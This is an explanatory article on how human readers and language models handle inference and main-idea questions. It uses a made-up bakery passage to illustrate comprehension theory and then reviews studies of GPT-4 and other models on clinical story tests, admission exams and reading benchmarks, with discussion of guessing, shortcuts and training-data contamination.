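# Reading comprehension failures in language models: inference questions and the main idea of a passage

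## What inference questions and main-idea questions ask of a reader

Reading comprehension is the ability to work out what a written text means. Examiners test it by setting a passage and asking questions about it, and AI researchers use the same method to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some questions only require the reader to find something written in the passage, but inference and main-idea questions require more. An inference question has an answer that the passage implies but does not state. A main-idea question is about the central point that the rest of the passage supports or develops. Language models have scored close to perfect on exams full of both kinds, but they have also failed at both, sometimes on texts that people find easy. Making sense of these results requires some idea of what a right answer involves, and psychologists had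 a fairly detailed account of that for human readers by the late 1970s.

### One passage and four questions

A short made-up passage is enough to show the differences:

> (1) The bakery in Harle depended on the bridge across the river. (2) Most of its customers lived on the far bank, and when engineers closed the bridge in January, the detour took forty minutes. (3) By March Marta Venn was baking thirty loaves a day instead of two hundred. (4) She sold the delivery van and the second oven, and let her assistant go. (5) The engineers finished their work on the last day of June. (6) That evening Marta ordered flour, yeast, butter and sugar, and set her alarm for three o'clock.

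| Question | Answer | Sentences needed | Outside knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated detail: how many loaves a day was Marta baking in March? | Thirty | 3 | None beyond English |
| Implied detail: why did Marta order ingredients at the end of June? | She expected her customers back | 2, 5, 6 | Bridges reopen after repairs; bakers stock up when they expect to sell more |
| Stated main idea: which sentence gives the main point? | Sentence 1 | 1, and the other five to see that they support it | Shops live on their customers |
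| Implied main idea: with sentence 1 struck out, what is the main point? | The bakery depended on the bridge | 2 to 6 | The same |

A reader could get the first question right while understanding very little. The question shares the words "loaves", "day", "Marta", "baking" and "March" with sentence 3, so the reader can find the right sentence by matching words, and that sentence contains only two numbers. This word overlap is one example of a shortcut, a cue that yields the right answer without the comprehension the examiner wanted to test.

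Readers also have a shortcut for finding a stated main idea, which is to pick the first sentence, and they tend to use it. *Comprehension*, Kintsch and Rawson's survey of the psychology of reading, describes a 1980 experiment by Kieras in which people read short texts and wrote down the main idea of each. Their answers were closer to the theme sentence when it opened the text than when it was in the middle, and an opening sentence that did not express the theme still biased answers toward itself. Repetition has a similar effect. In a 2001 study by Surber, readers were more likely to list a concept as a main topic if the text kept using the same label for it, whether or not the concept was important. Deleting sentence 1 of the bakery passage (and changing "its customers" to "the bakery's customers") removes the first-sentence shortcut, because the reader then has to compose the main idea.

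"The bakery and the bridge" would not answer a main-idea question because it is only a topic. McGraw Hill's *topic and stated main idea multiple choice exercise* makes the usual distinction that a topic is a word or phrase for what the paragraph is about, while a main idea is a sentence giving the author's most important point about it. Exams apply this distinction less strictly. *PALRACE* (2021), a set of high-school-level reading questions, groups together questions about what a passage is mainly about, what its best title would be, and what its purpose is, since all three concern the whole text. It classes inference questions, along with questions about facts and causes, as "local" because they depend on specific information. As Marta's order of ingredients shows, answering a local question can still require sentences from both ends of a passage. A clinical story test that researchers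 have given to language models combines the two distinctions, with questions on both stated and implied main ideas and both stated and implied details.

### Wording, propositions and the situation model

Kintsch and van Dijk (1978), in *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production*, begin by breaking a text into propositions. A proposition is a predicate with one or more arguments, roughly a verb or adjective and the things it applies to. If "she" is Marta, "She sold the delivery van" becomes (SELL, MARTA, VAN). Any paraphrase becomes the same proposition, so the notation can represent what a reader remembers after forgetting the exact wording.

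In their model, the reader takes in a text in chunks of about a sentence, because working memory is small. The reader keeps a few propositions (four, in the worked example) in a buffer and checks whether the new chunk shares an argument with any of them. If it does, the text is coherent so far. If not, the reader searches all the earlier text and, if that fails too, infers a proposition that closes the gap. Sentence 3 of the bakery passage requires such an inference, because "Marta Venn was baking thirty loaves" does not mention the bakery, its customers, the bridge or the engineers, and Marta has not come up before. Almost any reader infers that she works at the bakery, probably without noticing.

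The buffer also gives a rough explanation of why readers remember some ideas better than others. A good reader keeps the propositions that connect to many others in the buffer, and so processes them repeatedly. If each round gives a proposition a chance *p* of later recall, then after *k* rounds the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 0.1, the value in one of the paper's simulations, the chance of recall is 10 percent after one round and 41 percent after five. Earlier experiments had found that people recall the top-level propositions of a text two or three times as often as the low-level ones.

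Propositions are still close to the text. *Strategies of Discourse Comprehension*, a 1983 book by the same two authors, distinguishes them from the situation model, the reader's mental picture of what the text describes. Kintsch and Rawson illustrate it with a turtle that sits on a log while a fish swims under the log. Anyone who pictures the scene can see that the turtle is above the fish, without applying a rule about "above" and "under". For the bakery passage, the picture has a river with a baker on one side and most of the customers on the other, and a bridge that shuts and later reopens. A reader with that picture can make sense of Marta's order in June, which is otherwise rather puzzling.

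The same chapter gives the example of a reader who gets every proposition right in two sentences about heart valves but never connects them with what they know about the chambers of the heart. That reader could repeat the sentences and report that they were about valves, but could not work out how the heart functions. Naming the topic on a test is therefore weak evidence that a reader has a situation model.

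### Inferences that link and inferences that add

Readers make inferences so often that they rarely notice doing it. *Inferential Processing in Autistic and Non-Autistic Readers* (Howard, Martin and colleagues, 2026) gives a five-sentence passage about a boy watching an old man dig a hole in a road, followed by five easy questions, such as what the old man dug with. The passage states none of the answers, but most readers realise this only on reflection.

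Ma, Flor and Wang (2025) offer a useful way to sort inferences in *Automatic Generation of Inference Making Questions for Reading Comprehension Assessments*. In pronoun bridging, the reader uses a pronoun to link two sentences. For example, the reader must trace "she" back to Marta to say who sold the delivery van. In a text-connecting inference, the reader links sentences through other words. Sentence 5 does not mention the bridge, so the reader must connect "their work" to the closure in sentence 2 to say what work the engineers finished. In a gap-filling inference, the reader brings in general knowledge. To infer that Marta set her alarm for three so she could bake before the shop opened, the reader must know that bakers do this, because the passage does not explain it.

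Ma and colleagues classify all three as bridging inferences. It is clearer to call only the first two bridging inferences, because they link two parts of the text, and to call the third a gap-filling inference. In a bank of 192 questions for American pupils in grades 3 to 12, they found that 24 percent needed pronoun bridging, 10 percent needed a text-connecting inference and 9 percent needed a gap-filling inference. Another 8 percent only asked what a pronoun referred to.

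The types overlap. The inference about the engineers' work could also be called gap-filling, since it helps to know that engineers close bridges to repair them. When the same researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write 357 new questions for specified types of inference, raters found 93.8 percent of them good enough to use, but only 42.6 percent matched the type requested. The three expert raters at first agreed on the type only about 70 percent of the time, so the categories themselves may explain part of the low match rate. After a second look, their agreement rose to between 85 and 94 percent, but the model's score remained low.

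These inferences are not strict deductions, which must be true if the text is true. If Fred is taller than Mary and Mary is taller than Tim, then Fred must be taller than Tim. Kintsch and Rawson point out that many readers will not work this out unless asked, but they cannot make sense of "Fred parked the car. He locked the door" without taking the door to be the car's. The bakery passage also allows a strict deduction, that Marta was baking 170 fewer loaves a day in March than before. The conclusion that she expected her customers back is different, because a seventh sentence could overturn it while the first six remained true. An example is "She wanted to give the neighbours one last breakfast before she closed for good".

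The conclusion is still warranted because it accounts for the order, the alarm and the date together, and nothing in the passage supports the farewell breakfast. It is also possible that Marta hired her assistant back, but the passage offers no support for that either. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, use this looser standard to define textual entailment. A text entails a statement if a person reading the text would typically conclude that the statement is most likely true. The answer key to an inference question therefore depends on what people in general would conclude, so a test-taker can dispute it, unlike the answer "thirty".

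Readers also draw fewer inferences than a text would support. When they read that clouds gathered and a downpour lasted ten minutes, they infer that the clouds brought the rain. But according to Kintsch and Rawson, they do not necessarily predict rain when they read only about the clouds. An inference question helps readers by showing them where there is something to infer.

### How a text shrinks to its main idea

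The few general statements that remain when a reader reduces a text to its gist form its macrostructure. Kintsch and van Dijk give three rules for reaching it. Deletion drops a proposition that the reader does not need in order to interpret a later one. Generalization replaces several propositions with a single one that covers them, at the nearest level up. Construction replaces several propositions with a larger fact of which they are the usual conditions, parts or consequences. The bakery passage, without its first sentence, shrinks like this:

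1. **Deletion** removes Marta's surname, the months and the alarm. *Most of the bakery's customers lived on the far bank. Engineers closed the bridge, and the way round took forty minutes. Marta baked thirty loaves a day instead of two hundred. She sold the van and the second oven and let her assistant go. The engineers finished their work. Marta ordered flour, yeast, butter and sugar.*
2. **Generalization** turns the shopping list into ingredients, the van and oven into equipment, and the figures into comparisons. *Most of the bakery's customers lived on the far bank. Engineers closed the bridge, and the way round was long. Marta baked far fewer loaves. She sold equipment and let her assistant go. The engineers finished their work. Marta ordered ingredients.*
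3. **Construction** puts a larger event in place of each group. Fewer loaves, less equipment and no assistant are what a shrinking business consists of. *The closure cut the bakery off from most of its customers. The bakery shrank. When the bridge reopened, the bakery got ready to grow.*
4. **Construction again**, on those three sentences: *The bakery depended on the bridge.*

That is the sentence crossed out at the start. Steps 2 and 3 used outside knowledge, so even a main-idea question requires inference when every supporting sentence is visible.

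The rules don't specify what to keep. Kintsch and van Dijk held that this depends on a schema, meaning the reader's goals together with what the reader expects of a familiar type of text, such as a story or a research report. A labour inspector might reasonably keep the assistant and delete the bridge. They also held that when readers have no clear goal and the text has no conventional form, the gist is haphazard and no theory could predict it. A main-idea question has a single right answer only if the examiner and the reader approach the passage in the same way.

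The rules also don't specify when to stop reducing. The paper's example is the first paragraph of a report on whether Black Panther bumper stickers were getting students traffic tickets. That paragraph has 46 propositions, and the last round of reduction leaves only one, that someone did an experiment. This is true but would be a poor answer to a main-idea question. The round before it leaves roughly what an examiner would want, that a study in California looked into whether the stickers led to the tickets.

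Construction is the step that people find hard. Brown and Day (1983), in *Macrorules for Summarizing Texts*, asked 67 students, from fifth grade to the first year of college, to summarize two texts of about 500 words each. The researchers had removed the topic sentence from some paragraphs. Every age group left out trivial and repeated material about 90 percent of the time or more. Fifth graders hardly ever invented a missing topic sentence, while tenth graders did so a third of the time when one was needed and college students half the time. The choice of paragraphs probably doesn't explain this difficulty, because undergraduates who read versions with all the topic sentences in place used the ones that had been removed as often as the others. Still, a student may grasp a point and leave it out of a summary, so the college students' rate is not a human baseline for main-idea questions, which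 would be the score of people who took the same test under stated conditions.

### Wrong answers that look right

Most exams let the reader choose among options. The wrong ones are distractors, written to look plausible. A good distractor, according to Rodriguez, Kettler and Elliott (2014), in *Distractor Functioning in Modified Items for Test Accessibility*, attracts weaker students because it builds on a common misconception or an error in logic. For main-idea questions in the GRE, an American admission test for graduate school, Magoosh's *Main Idea Questions in GRE Reading Comprehension* names options that are too narrow or too broad as the standard traps. Two other types are common. For the bakery passage the four could be:

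- Too narrow: "Marta Venn had to sell some of her equipment."
- Too broad: "Small businesses depend on good transport."
- True but not central: "The engineers took about half a year to finish their work."
- Contradicted: "The bakery kept its customers during the closure."

A reader who picks the first option has stopped reducing the passage to its macrostructure too early, and one who picks the second has reduced it too far. A reader who picks the last has the events wrong. The percentage of right answers doesn't show which of these errors occurred. Word overlap tends to favour the narrow first option, which repeats the passage's own words, over a correct answer that paraphrases the whole passage.

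Shanahan on Literacy's *Why Main Idea is Not the Main Idea* warns against treating inference and main ideas as two separately scored skills in schoolchildren. It says reputable test makers do not report results by question type because they cannot do so honestly. This warning rests on research with human readers, and a language model may be uneven in ways that pupils are not. For a model, a breakdown by question type is worth having, as long as nobody treats the question types as separate skills.

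### Answer formats and chance scores

With *k* options and one right answer, random guessing scores 1/*k* on average, which is 25 percent for four options, 20 percent for five and 50 percent for true/false. If a test pairs a true statement with a false one and gives credit only for judging both correctly, guessing scores 25 percent. Guessing scores close to zero on free-text answers, but a person or another language model has to grade them, and the scores will depend on how strict the grader is.

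Guessing raises the expected score on a multiple-choice test above the share of answers the reader knows. If a reader knows a share *c* of the answers and guesses at the rest, the expected score with *k* options per question is *c* + (1 − *c*)/*k*. A score of 70 percent then corresponds to knowing 60 percent of the answers on a four-option test, but only 40 percent on a true/false test. Scores on short tests also vary more by chance. On 20 four-option questions, a pure guesser averages 5 right and gets 8 or more about one time in ten.

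Few readers guess blindly, though, so the score that test-takers reach without seeing the passage is a better floor than 1/*k*. In *BERT-based distractor generation for Swedish reading comprehension questions using a small-scale dataset* (2021), 54 people answered 102 four-option questions without seeing the texts. They averaged about 62 right, where chance would give 25 or 26. A program had written the distractors, and many fooled hardly anyone, so careful exam writers would presumably write more convincing ones. For *PALRACE*, two graduate students checked that people could not easily guess the answers without the passage.

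### What a language model does with a passage

A language model first splits the passage into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Latent semantic analysis, a method older than today's models, also represented meaning by numbers. Kintsch and Rawson describe how it compared the contexts in which words occurred across about 40,000 documents. It gave "doctor" and "physician" a similarity score of 0.61, and "telephone" and "shark" a score of 0.01. It ignored word order, whereas a language model keeps track of order and adjusts each token's numbers to fit the passage.

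It makes that adjustment through attention. In each of many layers, the model assigns every earlier token a weight for the current one and mixes in information from those tokens accordingly. At "She" in sentence 4, a large weight on "Marta" brings in the information the model needs for pronoun bridging. Kintsch and van Dijk's reader holds only a few propositions in a buffer and must search back for the rest, whereas a model can use the entire passage at every step, provided it fits in the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. When the model misses a link, the relevant tokens probably got too little weight or later layers made poor use of them.

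A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. In training, a program shows the model enormous amounts of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that came next becomes more probable. The model also picks up knowledge for filling gaps in a passage this way, such as the link between bakers and early mornings, which text about bakers often mentions. Further training gets the model to answer questions instead of just continuing the text. On a multiple-choice test, the passage, the question and the options form one long text, and the model's answer is the letter it writes next or the letter it gives the highest probability. Developers don't build in a component for propositions, a macrostructure or a situation model. If a model has something like these, it arose in training, and researchers need experiments to detect it.

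A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. If asked why Marta ordered ingredients, it might first write that the engineers had closed the bridge, that they finished in June, that the bridge was therefore probably open, and that most of the customers lived on the other side. Each step becomes part of the text that the model attends to, so it can split one large inference into several smaller ones. It can also consider the distractors one at a time. A wrong step also stays in the text, and the answer may rest on it unless the model corrects it later.

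## A clinical story test and admission exams given to models

Speech therapists use the Discourse Comprehension Test, a set of short stories with questions, to find out how well people follow a text after a brain injury. The questions combine the two distinctions from the bakery example, so each is about a main idea or a detail that the story either states or implies. Shultz, Wise and Nobandegani (2025), in *Text understanding in GPT-4 versus humans*, gave the test to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

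Each story is about 200 words long, mildly funny, and easy enough for a reader in fifth or sixth grade. In one of them, some women hold a garage sale. They make iced tea and sit in the shade until a man drives up in an old truck and asks about a lumpy mattress, which they had meant to leave out for the trash collectors. He wants it because his "no-good father-in-law" is coming to visit. Eight yes/no questions go with each story, two of each type:

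| Type | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated main idea | Was the mattress in terrible condition? | Yes |
| Implied main idea | Was the man fond of his father-in-law? | No |
| Stated detail | Did the women put up a sign at a shopping center? | Yes |
| Implied detail | Was the man married? | Yes |

"Main idea" here means any central information that the rest of the story elaborates, which is looser than its meaning in a main-idea question. The reader never has to state or choose the point of the story, and the question about the father-in-law is an inference question about something important. A high score on this test is therefore decent evidence that a model can answer inference questions, but weak evidence that it can answer main-idea questions.

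Shultz and colleagues used 11 of the 12 stories, because the twelfth has true/false questions. On 3 March 2024 they gave each one to Microsoft's Copilot, which was using GPT-4, and collected 88 answers. For a human baseline they took 1,600 answers from a 1995 study by Nicholas and Brookshire, in which 40 adults without brain damage answered questions on five stories each. Those adults listened to the stories and answered from memory, with five seconds per answer. GPT-4 had the full text in its context window, so the comparison slightly favors the model.

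The test's main advantage is that its stories probably weren't in GPT-4's training data, because the publisher keeps them from the public so that patients can't prepare. The 1995 article did, however, print the garage sale story as an example.

### Six hedged answers

GPT-4 got all 44 stated questions right and 38 of the 44 implied ones. It gave no wrong answers. On the other six questions it declined to answer yes or no and wrote something like "not specified". One of these hedges was on an implied main idea and five were on implied details. The comparison with people depends on how many points a hedge is worth:

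| Questions | People | GPT-4, hedge worth 0.5 | GPT-4, hedge worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.1% | 96.6% | 93.2% |
| Stated | 96.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Implied | 90.5% | 93.2% | 86.4% |

Shultz and colleagues prefer half credit, and report the implied questions only on that basis. The bottom right figure follows from their counts. One argument for half credit is that a person who was unsure had to guess, and would have guessed right about half the time. But zero seems the better score for inference questions. Answering "not specified" to an implied question is a mistake, because the story does settle the matter and the test is meant to measure whether the reader notices. Scoring those answers as zero turns GPT-4's small lead over people into a small deficit.

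The hedges also cluster in questions about implied details. GPT-4 answered only 17 of 22 of these, compared with 21 of 22 about implied main ideas. People did worst on implied details too, and Shultz and colleagues suggest that readers forget details and that inferences take extra effort. Forgetting can't explain the model's hedges, because it had access to the whole story when it answered.

When asked whether it was cold on the day of the garage sale, GPT-4 answered "No", which matches the key, but added that the story gives no information about the temperature. The iced tea and the shade in the story suggest that it wasn't cold. So the model can match the key on an inference question without making the inference, and on a yes/no question it has a one in two chance of doing so by guessing.

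How much can 44 questions show? The Wilson interval is a standard way to find the range of true success rates that fit an observed score. For an observed rate *p* on *n* questions, its ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With 38 right out of 44, the interval runs from 73 to 94 percent. Treating the half credits as if they made 41 right answers moves it to between 82 and 98 percent. The human score of 90.5 percent lies inside both. The data therefore fit a model that misses a quarter of such questions, and they also fit one that is better than people. Even the perfect score on stated questions leaves some room, since a model with a true success rate of 94 percent would get 44 out of 44 about one time in fifteen. The real uncertainty is larger still, because the questions come in groups of eight on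 the same story and GPT-4 answered each group only once.

In a follow-up a month later, Shultz and colleagues asked GPT-4 to summarize the same stories. The summaries were short and accurate, with hardly any inferences. When the prompt also asked for main ideas that the story leaves unstated, the model produced 54 new inferences, about five per story. The researchers did not report a grade for how well the stories support them. One inference about the garage sale was that the women had shown "community spirit", which is harmless but does little to explain why the man wanted the mattress.

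### Fourteen questions from a law school exam

People score so high on the Discourse Comprehension Test that a better reader has little room to score higher. Shultz and colleagues therefore turned to the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, which has much harder passages. On 31 May 2024 they gave GPT-4 three single passages and one pair of passages from a practice test, with 14 questions in all, and asked it to justify each answer. GPT-4 answered all 14 questions correctly.

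One passage reports an economist's argument that the Dutch tulip prices of 1637 were not a speculative bubble, since a rare bulb was worth a fortune to an owner who could grow millions of cheap bulbs from it. The question asks which case is most like that of someone who buys such a bulb at a very high price and later sells one of the same variety for far less. One wrong answer describes an art dealer who takes a loss on a painting that critics have come to think less of. Another describes a buyer of rare motorcycle parts who has to sell them cheaply when substitutes appear. In both, a high price is followed by a low one, but the buyer doesn't make copies of what they bought. GPT-4 chose the correct answer, a publisher who pays a great deal for a novel and sells affordable copies, and cited the copying as its reason. The passage never mentions publishers or novels, so word overlap could not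 have led GPT-4 to that answer.

The result is impressive, but 14 questions are very few. A model with a true success rate of 81 percent would get all of them right about one time in twenty. The practice test was also available online with the test maker's explanation of every answer, so GPT-4 may have read both in training. Shultz and colleagues also count it in GPT-4's favour that its explanations were shorter than the test maker's, by between 103 and 186 words on average. But the test maker was writing for students who had got the question wrong, and they may well need the extra words.

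### From RACE to GPT-4's exam percentiles

Researchers were giving models school exams several years before GPT-4. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) contains 97,687 four-option questions on 27,933 passages from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. Teachers wrote the questions to test pupils and worded the answer options themselves. In most large question sets of the time, the answer was a phrase copied from the text, which a program could often find by matching words. Crowd workers who labelled 500 of the RACE questions judged that 59 percent needed reasoning from one or more sentences. The corresponding figure for SQuAD, a popular set of questions about Wikipedia articles, was about 21 percent.

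RACE includes main-idea questions, often as a choice of title. One passage gives tips on eating sensibly at holiday parties. The right title is "How to avoid weight gain over holidays", and the distractor "Do's and don'ts for keeping slim and fit" is too broad.

The first scores were poor. The best neural network got 44.1 percent and a program that picked the option with the most word overlap got 32.2 percent, compared with 24.9 percent for random guessing and 73.3 percent for crowd workers. Lai and colleagues also give a human "ceiling" of 94.5 percent, which is their estimate of the share of questions that have one clear right answer, not a score anyone achieved. The crowd workers' score is the only human baseline in the paper, and the researchers doubted that all the workers had read carefully.

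Crowd workers did best on questions that repeat the words of the passage and worst on those that need reasoning. The neural networks scored about the same on both. By the end of 2019, models trained on far more text had passed the crowd workers' overall score.

OpenAI then tried GPT-4 on whole admission exams. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares it with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT:

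| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, reading and writing (college admission) | 87th percentile | 93rd percentile |
| GRE, verbal (graduate school) | 63rd percentile | 99th percentile |
| LSAT (law school) | 40th percentile | 88th percentile |

These percentiles cover more than reading comprehension. The GRE's verbal section has many vocabulary questions, and the LSAT still included logic puzzles in 2023. GPT-4 also did not do well on every exam with reading passages. It scored 2 out of 5, between the 8th and 22nd percentiles, on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American high school students take for college credit. Essays account for part of the low mark, but GPT-4 got only 69 percent on the multiple-choice part, compared with 90 percent on the SAT's reading questions. It got 51 percent on the multiple-choice part of the Advanced Placement exam in English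 language. Literary passages may well demand more inference, but OpenAI does not break any of these scores down by question type.

Small differences between such scores mean little. GPT-4's GRE score of 169 corresponds to 39 right answers out of 40 under the formula in the same report. Another table there gives its accuracy on GRE verbal questions as 90 percent, which would be 36 out of 40. The two figures presumably come from different runs or different versions of the exam. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) reports that GPT-4o got 60 of 66 SAT reading and writing questions right, or 90.9 percent, and compares this with 88.75 percent for GPT-4. But the GPT-4 figure is its scaled score of 710 divided by the maximum of 800, not the share of questions it got right, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4o reads better.

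### Accuracy by question type

Tang, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Ready for English Standardized Tests?*, do report scores by type. Their question set, ESTBOOK, has 10,576 questions of 29 types from the SAT, the GRE, the GMAT for business schools, and the TOEFL and IELTS tests of English as a foreign language. The TOEFL reading questions give the most useful breakdown. These are the scores, with partial credit, when the prompt encouraged each model to reason step by step:

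| Model | Facts | Inference and reference | Text and sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.8 | 85.1 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4V | 86.3 | 85.3 | 86.1 |
| Gemini-Pro | 86.3 | 84.1 | 67.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.8 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 71.0 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 70.2 | 65.1 | 76.8 |

Five of the six models did worse on inference than on facts, by between 1 point (GPT-4V) and 25 points (Claude 3 Opus). The categories only roughly match inference and main-idea questions. "Inference and reference" includes questions about what a word means or what a pronoun refers to. "Text and sentence" combines summarizing the passage with simplifying a sentence and finding the right place to insert one. A model could therefore do well in that column and still be bad at identifying main ideas.

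The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the type of question. Llama 3.2 got 46.3 percent of GRE reading questions right with five worked examples in the prompt, and 77.6 percent with instructions to explore several lines of reasoning and pick the best. GPT-4o's score on GMAT reading rose from 85.5 to 96.6 percent with the same change. A low score may therefore mean only that the model answered without enough reasoning.

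ESTBOOK has no human baseline, but *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) has a good one. Its 240 reading questions come from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which American pupils take in grades 4, 8 and 12, and the government publishes the share of pupils who chose each option. The newest of the 11 models in the study was o3-mini, a small reasoning model from January 2025. It got 95 percent right on the grade 4 questions, 96 percent on grade 8 and 85 percent on grade 12.

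To turn scores into percentiles, Srivatsa and colleagues used the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing. It gives the chance that a reader of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly as

*e*^(*θ* − *b*) / (1 + *e*^(*θ* − *b*)).

They estimated *b* as ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), where *p* is the share of pupils who got the question right. If 60 percent of pupils did, *b* is about −0.41. An average pupil, with an ability of 0, then has a 60 percent chance of answering correctly, and a reader with an ability of 1 has an 80 percent chance. If pupils' abilities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, that reader is at the 84th percentile. They chose this standard deviation by convention and did not measure it, so the percentiles are rougher than the raw scores. By this method, they put o3-mini at the 99th percentile in grades 4 and 8 and the 87th in grade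 12.

The drop in grade 12 fits the idea that models find inference harder than finding facts, since the older pupils' questions ask for more interpretation. But their passages are also longer, and the study doesn't break down results by question type. It also has only 67 grade 12 questions, so o3-mini's 57 correct answers are compatible with any true success rate from 75 to 92 percent. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, also got 57 right.

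The highest scores in any of these studies come from a test with no passages to interpret. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models*, Jain, Hollander and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models the questions from SARA, a reading assessment that 2,142 students had taken. GPT-4o scored 98.8 percent and the reasoning model o1 scored 99.1 percent, while the students averaged 87.6 percent. SARA's five subtests cover recognizing words, vocabulary, word forms, completing sentences and reading sentences quickly. They include no main-idea questions and no inference questions about a passage, although Jain and colleagues describe the scores as results on reading comprehension.

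*MRCEval* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is at the other extreme. It tested 28 models on 2,103 multiple-choice questions covering 13 reading skills, and no model reached 60 percent overall. Identifying the main idea is not one of the 13 skills. The closest to gap-filling inference is "commonsense knowledge", whose questions require reading between the lines of people's accounts of everyday life. Llama 3.3 70B had the best score on these questions, 73.5 percent, while GPT-4o got 58.5 percent and o3-mini 54.5 percent.

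GPT-4o's other scores on the same benchmark varied widely. It got 90.9 percent on questions about people, places and things named in the passage, and 81.5 percent on questions that require combining several facts in sequence. It got only 12 percent on questions where the passage contradicted what it had learned in training and the right answer followed the passage. Mistral 7B, one of the weakest models overall, got 52 percent on those questions. Ma, Peng and colleagues think that larger models remember more facts and rely on them too much. Knowledge that helps a model fill gaps in an ordinary passage can mislead it when the passage describes something unusual.

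### Why the results differ so much

GPT-4o scored 99 percent on SARA, between 84 and 97 percent on the GRE and GMAT reading questions in ESTBOOK, and 56 percent on MRCEval. Since the model is nominally the same, most of the difference must come from the questions and prompts.

To build MRCEval, Ma, Peng and colleagues gave a large pool of questions to three small models and kept a question only if at least one of them got it wrong. This is a sensible way to find hard questions, but GPT-4o's score of 56 percent on them doesn't mean that it fails at 44 percent of ordinary reading. The filter also tends to keep questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Suppose that 3 percent of the pool had a wrong key, and that at least one small model missed every one of those but only 30 percent of the sound questions. Faulty questions would then make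 up about 9 percent of the benchmark. Ma, Peng and colleagues removed most of the faulty questions they found in the worst-affected sets, but they still describe some in which GPT-4o, which had written the options, put the right answer under the wrong letter or supplied several right answers.

Tang and colleagues conclude that models have "limited effectiveness" on standardized English tests and are not yet adequate tutors. That conclusion rests largely on maths and data questions. On the GMAT questions that combine text with tables and charts, no model scored above 23 percent with any prompt, but the reading scores are far better. The models were also old by the time the paper appeared in 2025. GPT-4V dates from 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, which had the largest gap between fact and inference questions, dates from March 2024.

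All of these scores are now out of date. The newest models in any of the studies date from early 2025, and the models of late 2026 would very probably do better on most of the same questions. For these newer models, the more pressing question is whether a high score on such an exam still shows that they can read.

### Answering without the passage

Researchers can look for shortcuts directly by hiding the passage and giving the model only the question and the options. The resulting score is the hidden-passage baseline. If it is well above chance, the model can get many of the answers from general knowledge or from the way the options are written.

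The sample passage that Lai and colleagues print from RACE shows how easily some questions can be answered without the passage. It describes how Rowland Hill invented the postage stamp after meeting a girl who couldn't afford to collect a letter. One question asks where the first stamp was made, and another asks who thought of the idea. Anyone who knows a little postal history can answer both without reading the story, and language models know a great deal of it. Srivatsa and colleagues compare their models only with random choice, not with models that answer with the passage hidden. People can do well without the passage too, as the test-takers in the Swedish study did.

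Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly with the passage and 60 without it. If it still gets those 60 right with the passage, the passage has helped it answer 30 of the 40 questions it missed before, or 75 percent. That is a fairer measure of reading than the 90 percent, and it differs between two models with the same exam score if one knows more to begin with. The researcher can also drop every question that the model answers correctly without the passage, preferably after several attempts to allow for lucky guesses, and score it on the rest.

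Hiding the question but not the passage or options tests for a different shortcut. If only one option fits the passage, the model can choose it without seeing the question. Title questions are especially vulnerable because the options alone show that the question asks for a title. The RACE passage about holiday eating opens with a question about loving holidays but hating gaining weight, and the right title contains both "holidays" and "weight". A model that matched the options to that first sentence would get this main-idea question right without reducing the passage to its macrostructure.

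Programs that only match words give such a baseline for a whole test. The one that scored 32.2 percent on RACE scored 51.5 percent on MCTest, an earlier set of stories for seven-year-olds. Chance is about 25 percent on both, so RACE is evidently much harder to solve by word overlap. But even when a crude program scores low, a model could be using subtler shortcuts, and one that scores high with the passage hidden may still use the passage when it has it. Other researchers have asked models to point to the sentences that support an answer, which tests more directly what the answer is based on.

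### Exam questions in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. It can raise the model's score without improving its reading. Published exams are especially prone to it because websites copy them and students discuss the answers.

A company can search its model's training data for exam questions. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from the exams and the training data, then picked three random 50-character strings from each question. It counted a question as contaminated if any of them appeared in the training data. By this measure, 39 percent of the LSAT was contaminated, as were 25 percent of the GRE verbal section and 12 percent of the SAT reading and writing section. OpenAI then scored GPT-4 again without the contaminated questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

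Leaving out the contaminated questions made no difference to the SAT and GRE scores, and it raised GPT-4's LSAT result from the 88th percentile to the 97th. Shultz and colleagues, who cite the higher figure, take this as evidence that GPT-4 was reading rather than remembering. The result does count against the simplest worry, that the model had memorized the answers, but the contaminated questions may have been harder than the others, so memory could have helped with them without showing up in the comparison. The search for contaminated questions also misses any that someone has reworded even slightly. It can also flag a question the model has never seen, because exam writers take many passages from published books and articles, and the matching string may come from the passage alone.

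Outsiders can't search a commercial model's training data, so they have to question the model itself to find out whether it was trained on a test. One technique is to name the test in the prompt. *Notes on Applicability of GPT-4 to Document Understanding* (2024) describes a trial of this on GPT-4, using two sets of questions about scanned documents and infographics. The prompt named either the set the question came from or a different one. If the right name raises the score and a wrong name doesn't, the questions were probably in the training data. The results were inconclusive, though they suggested that both sets may have been in the training data of the text-only versions.

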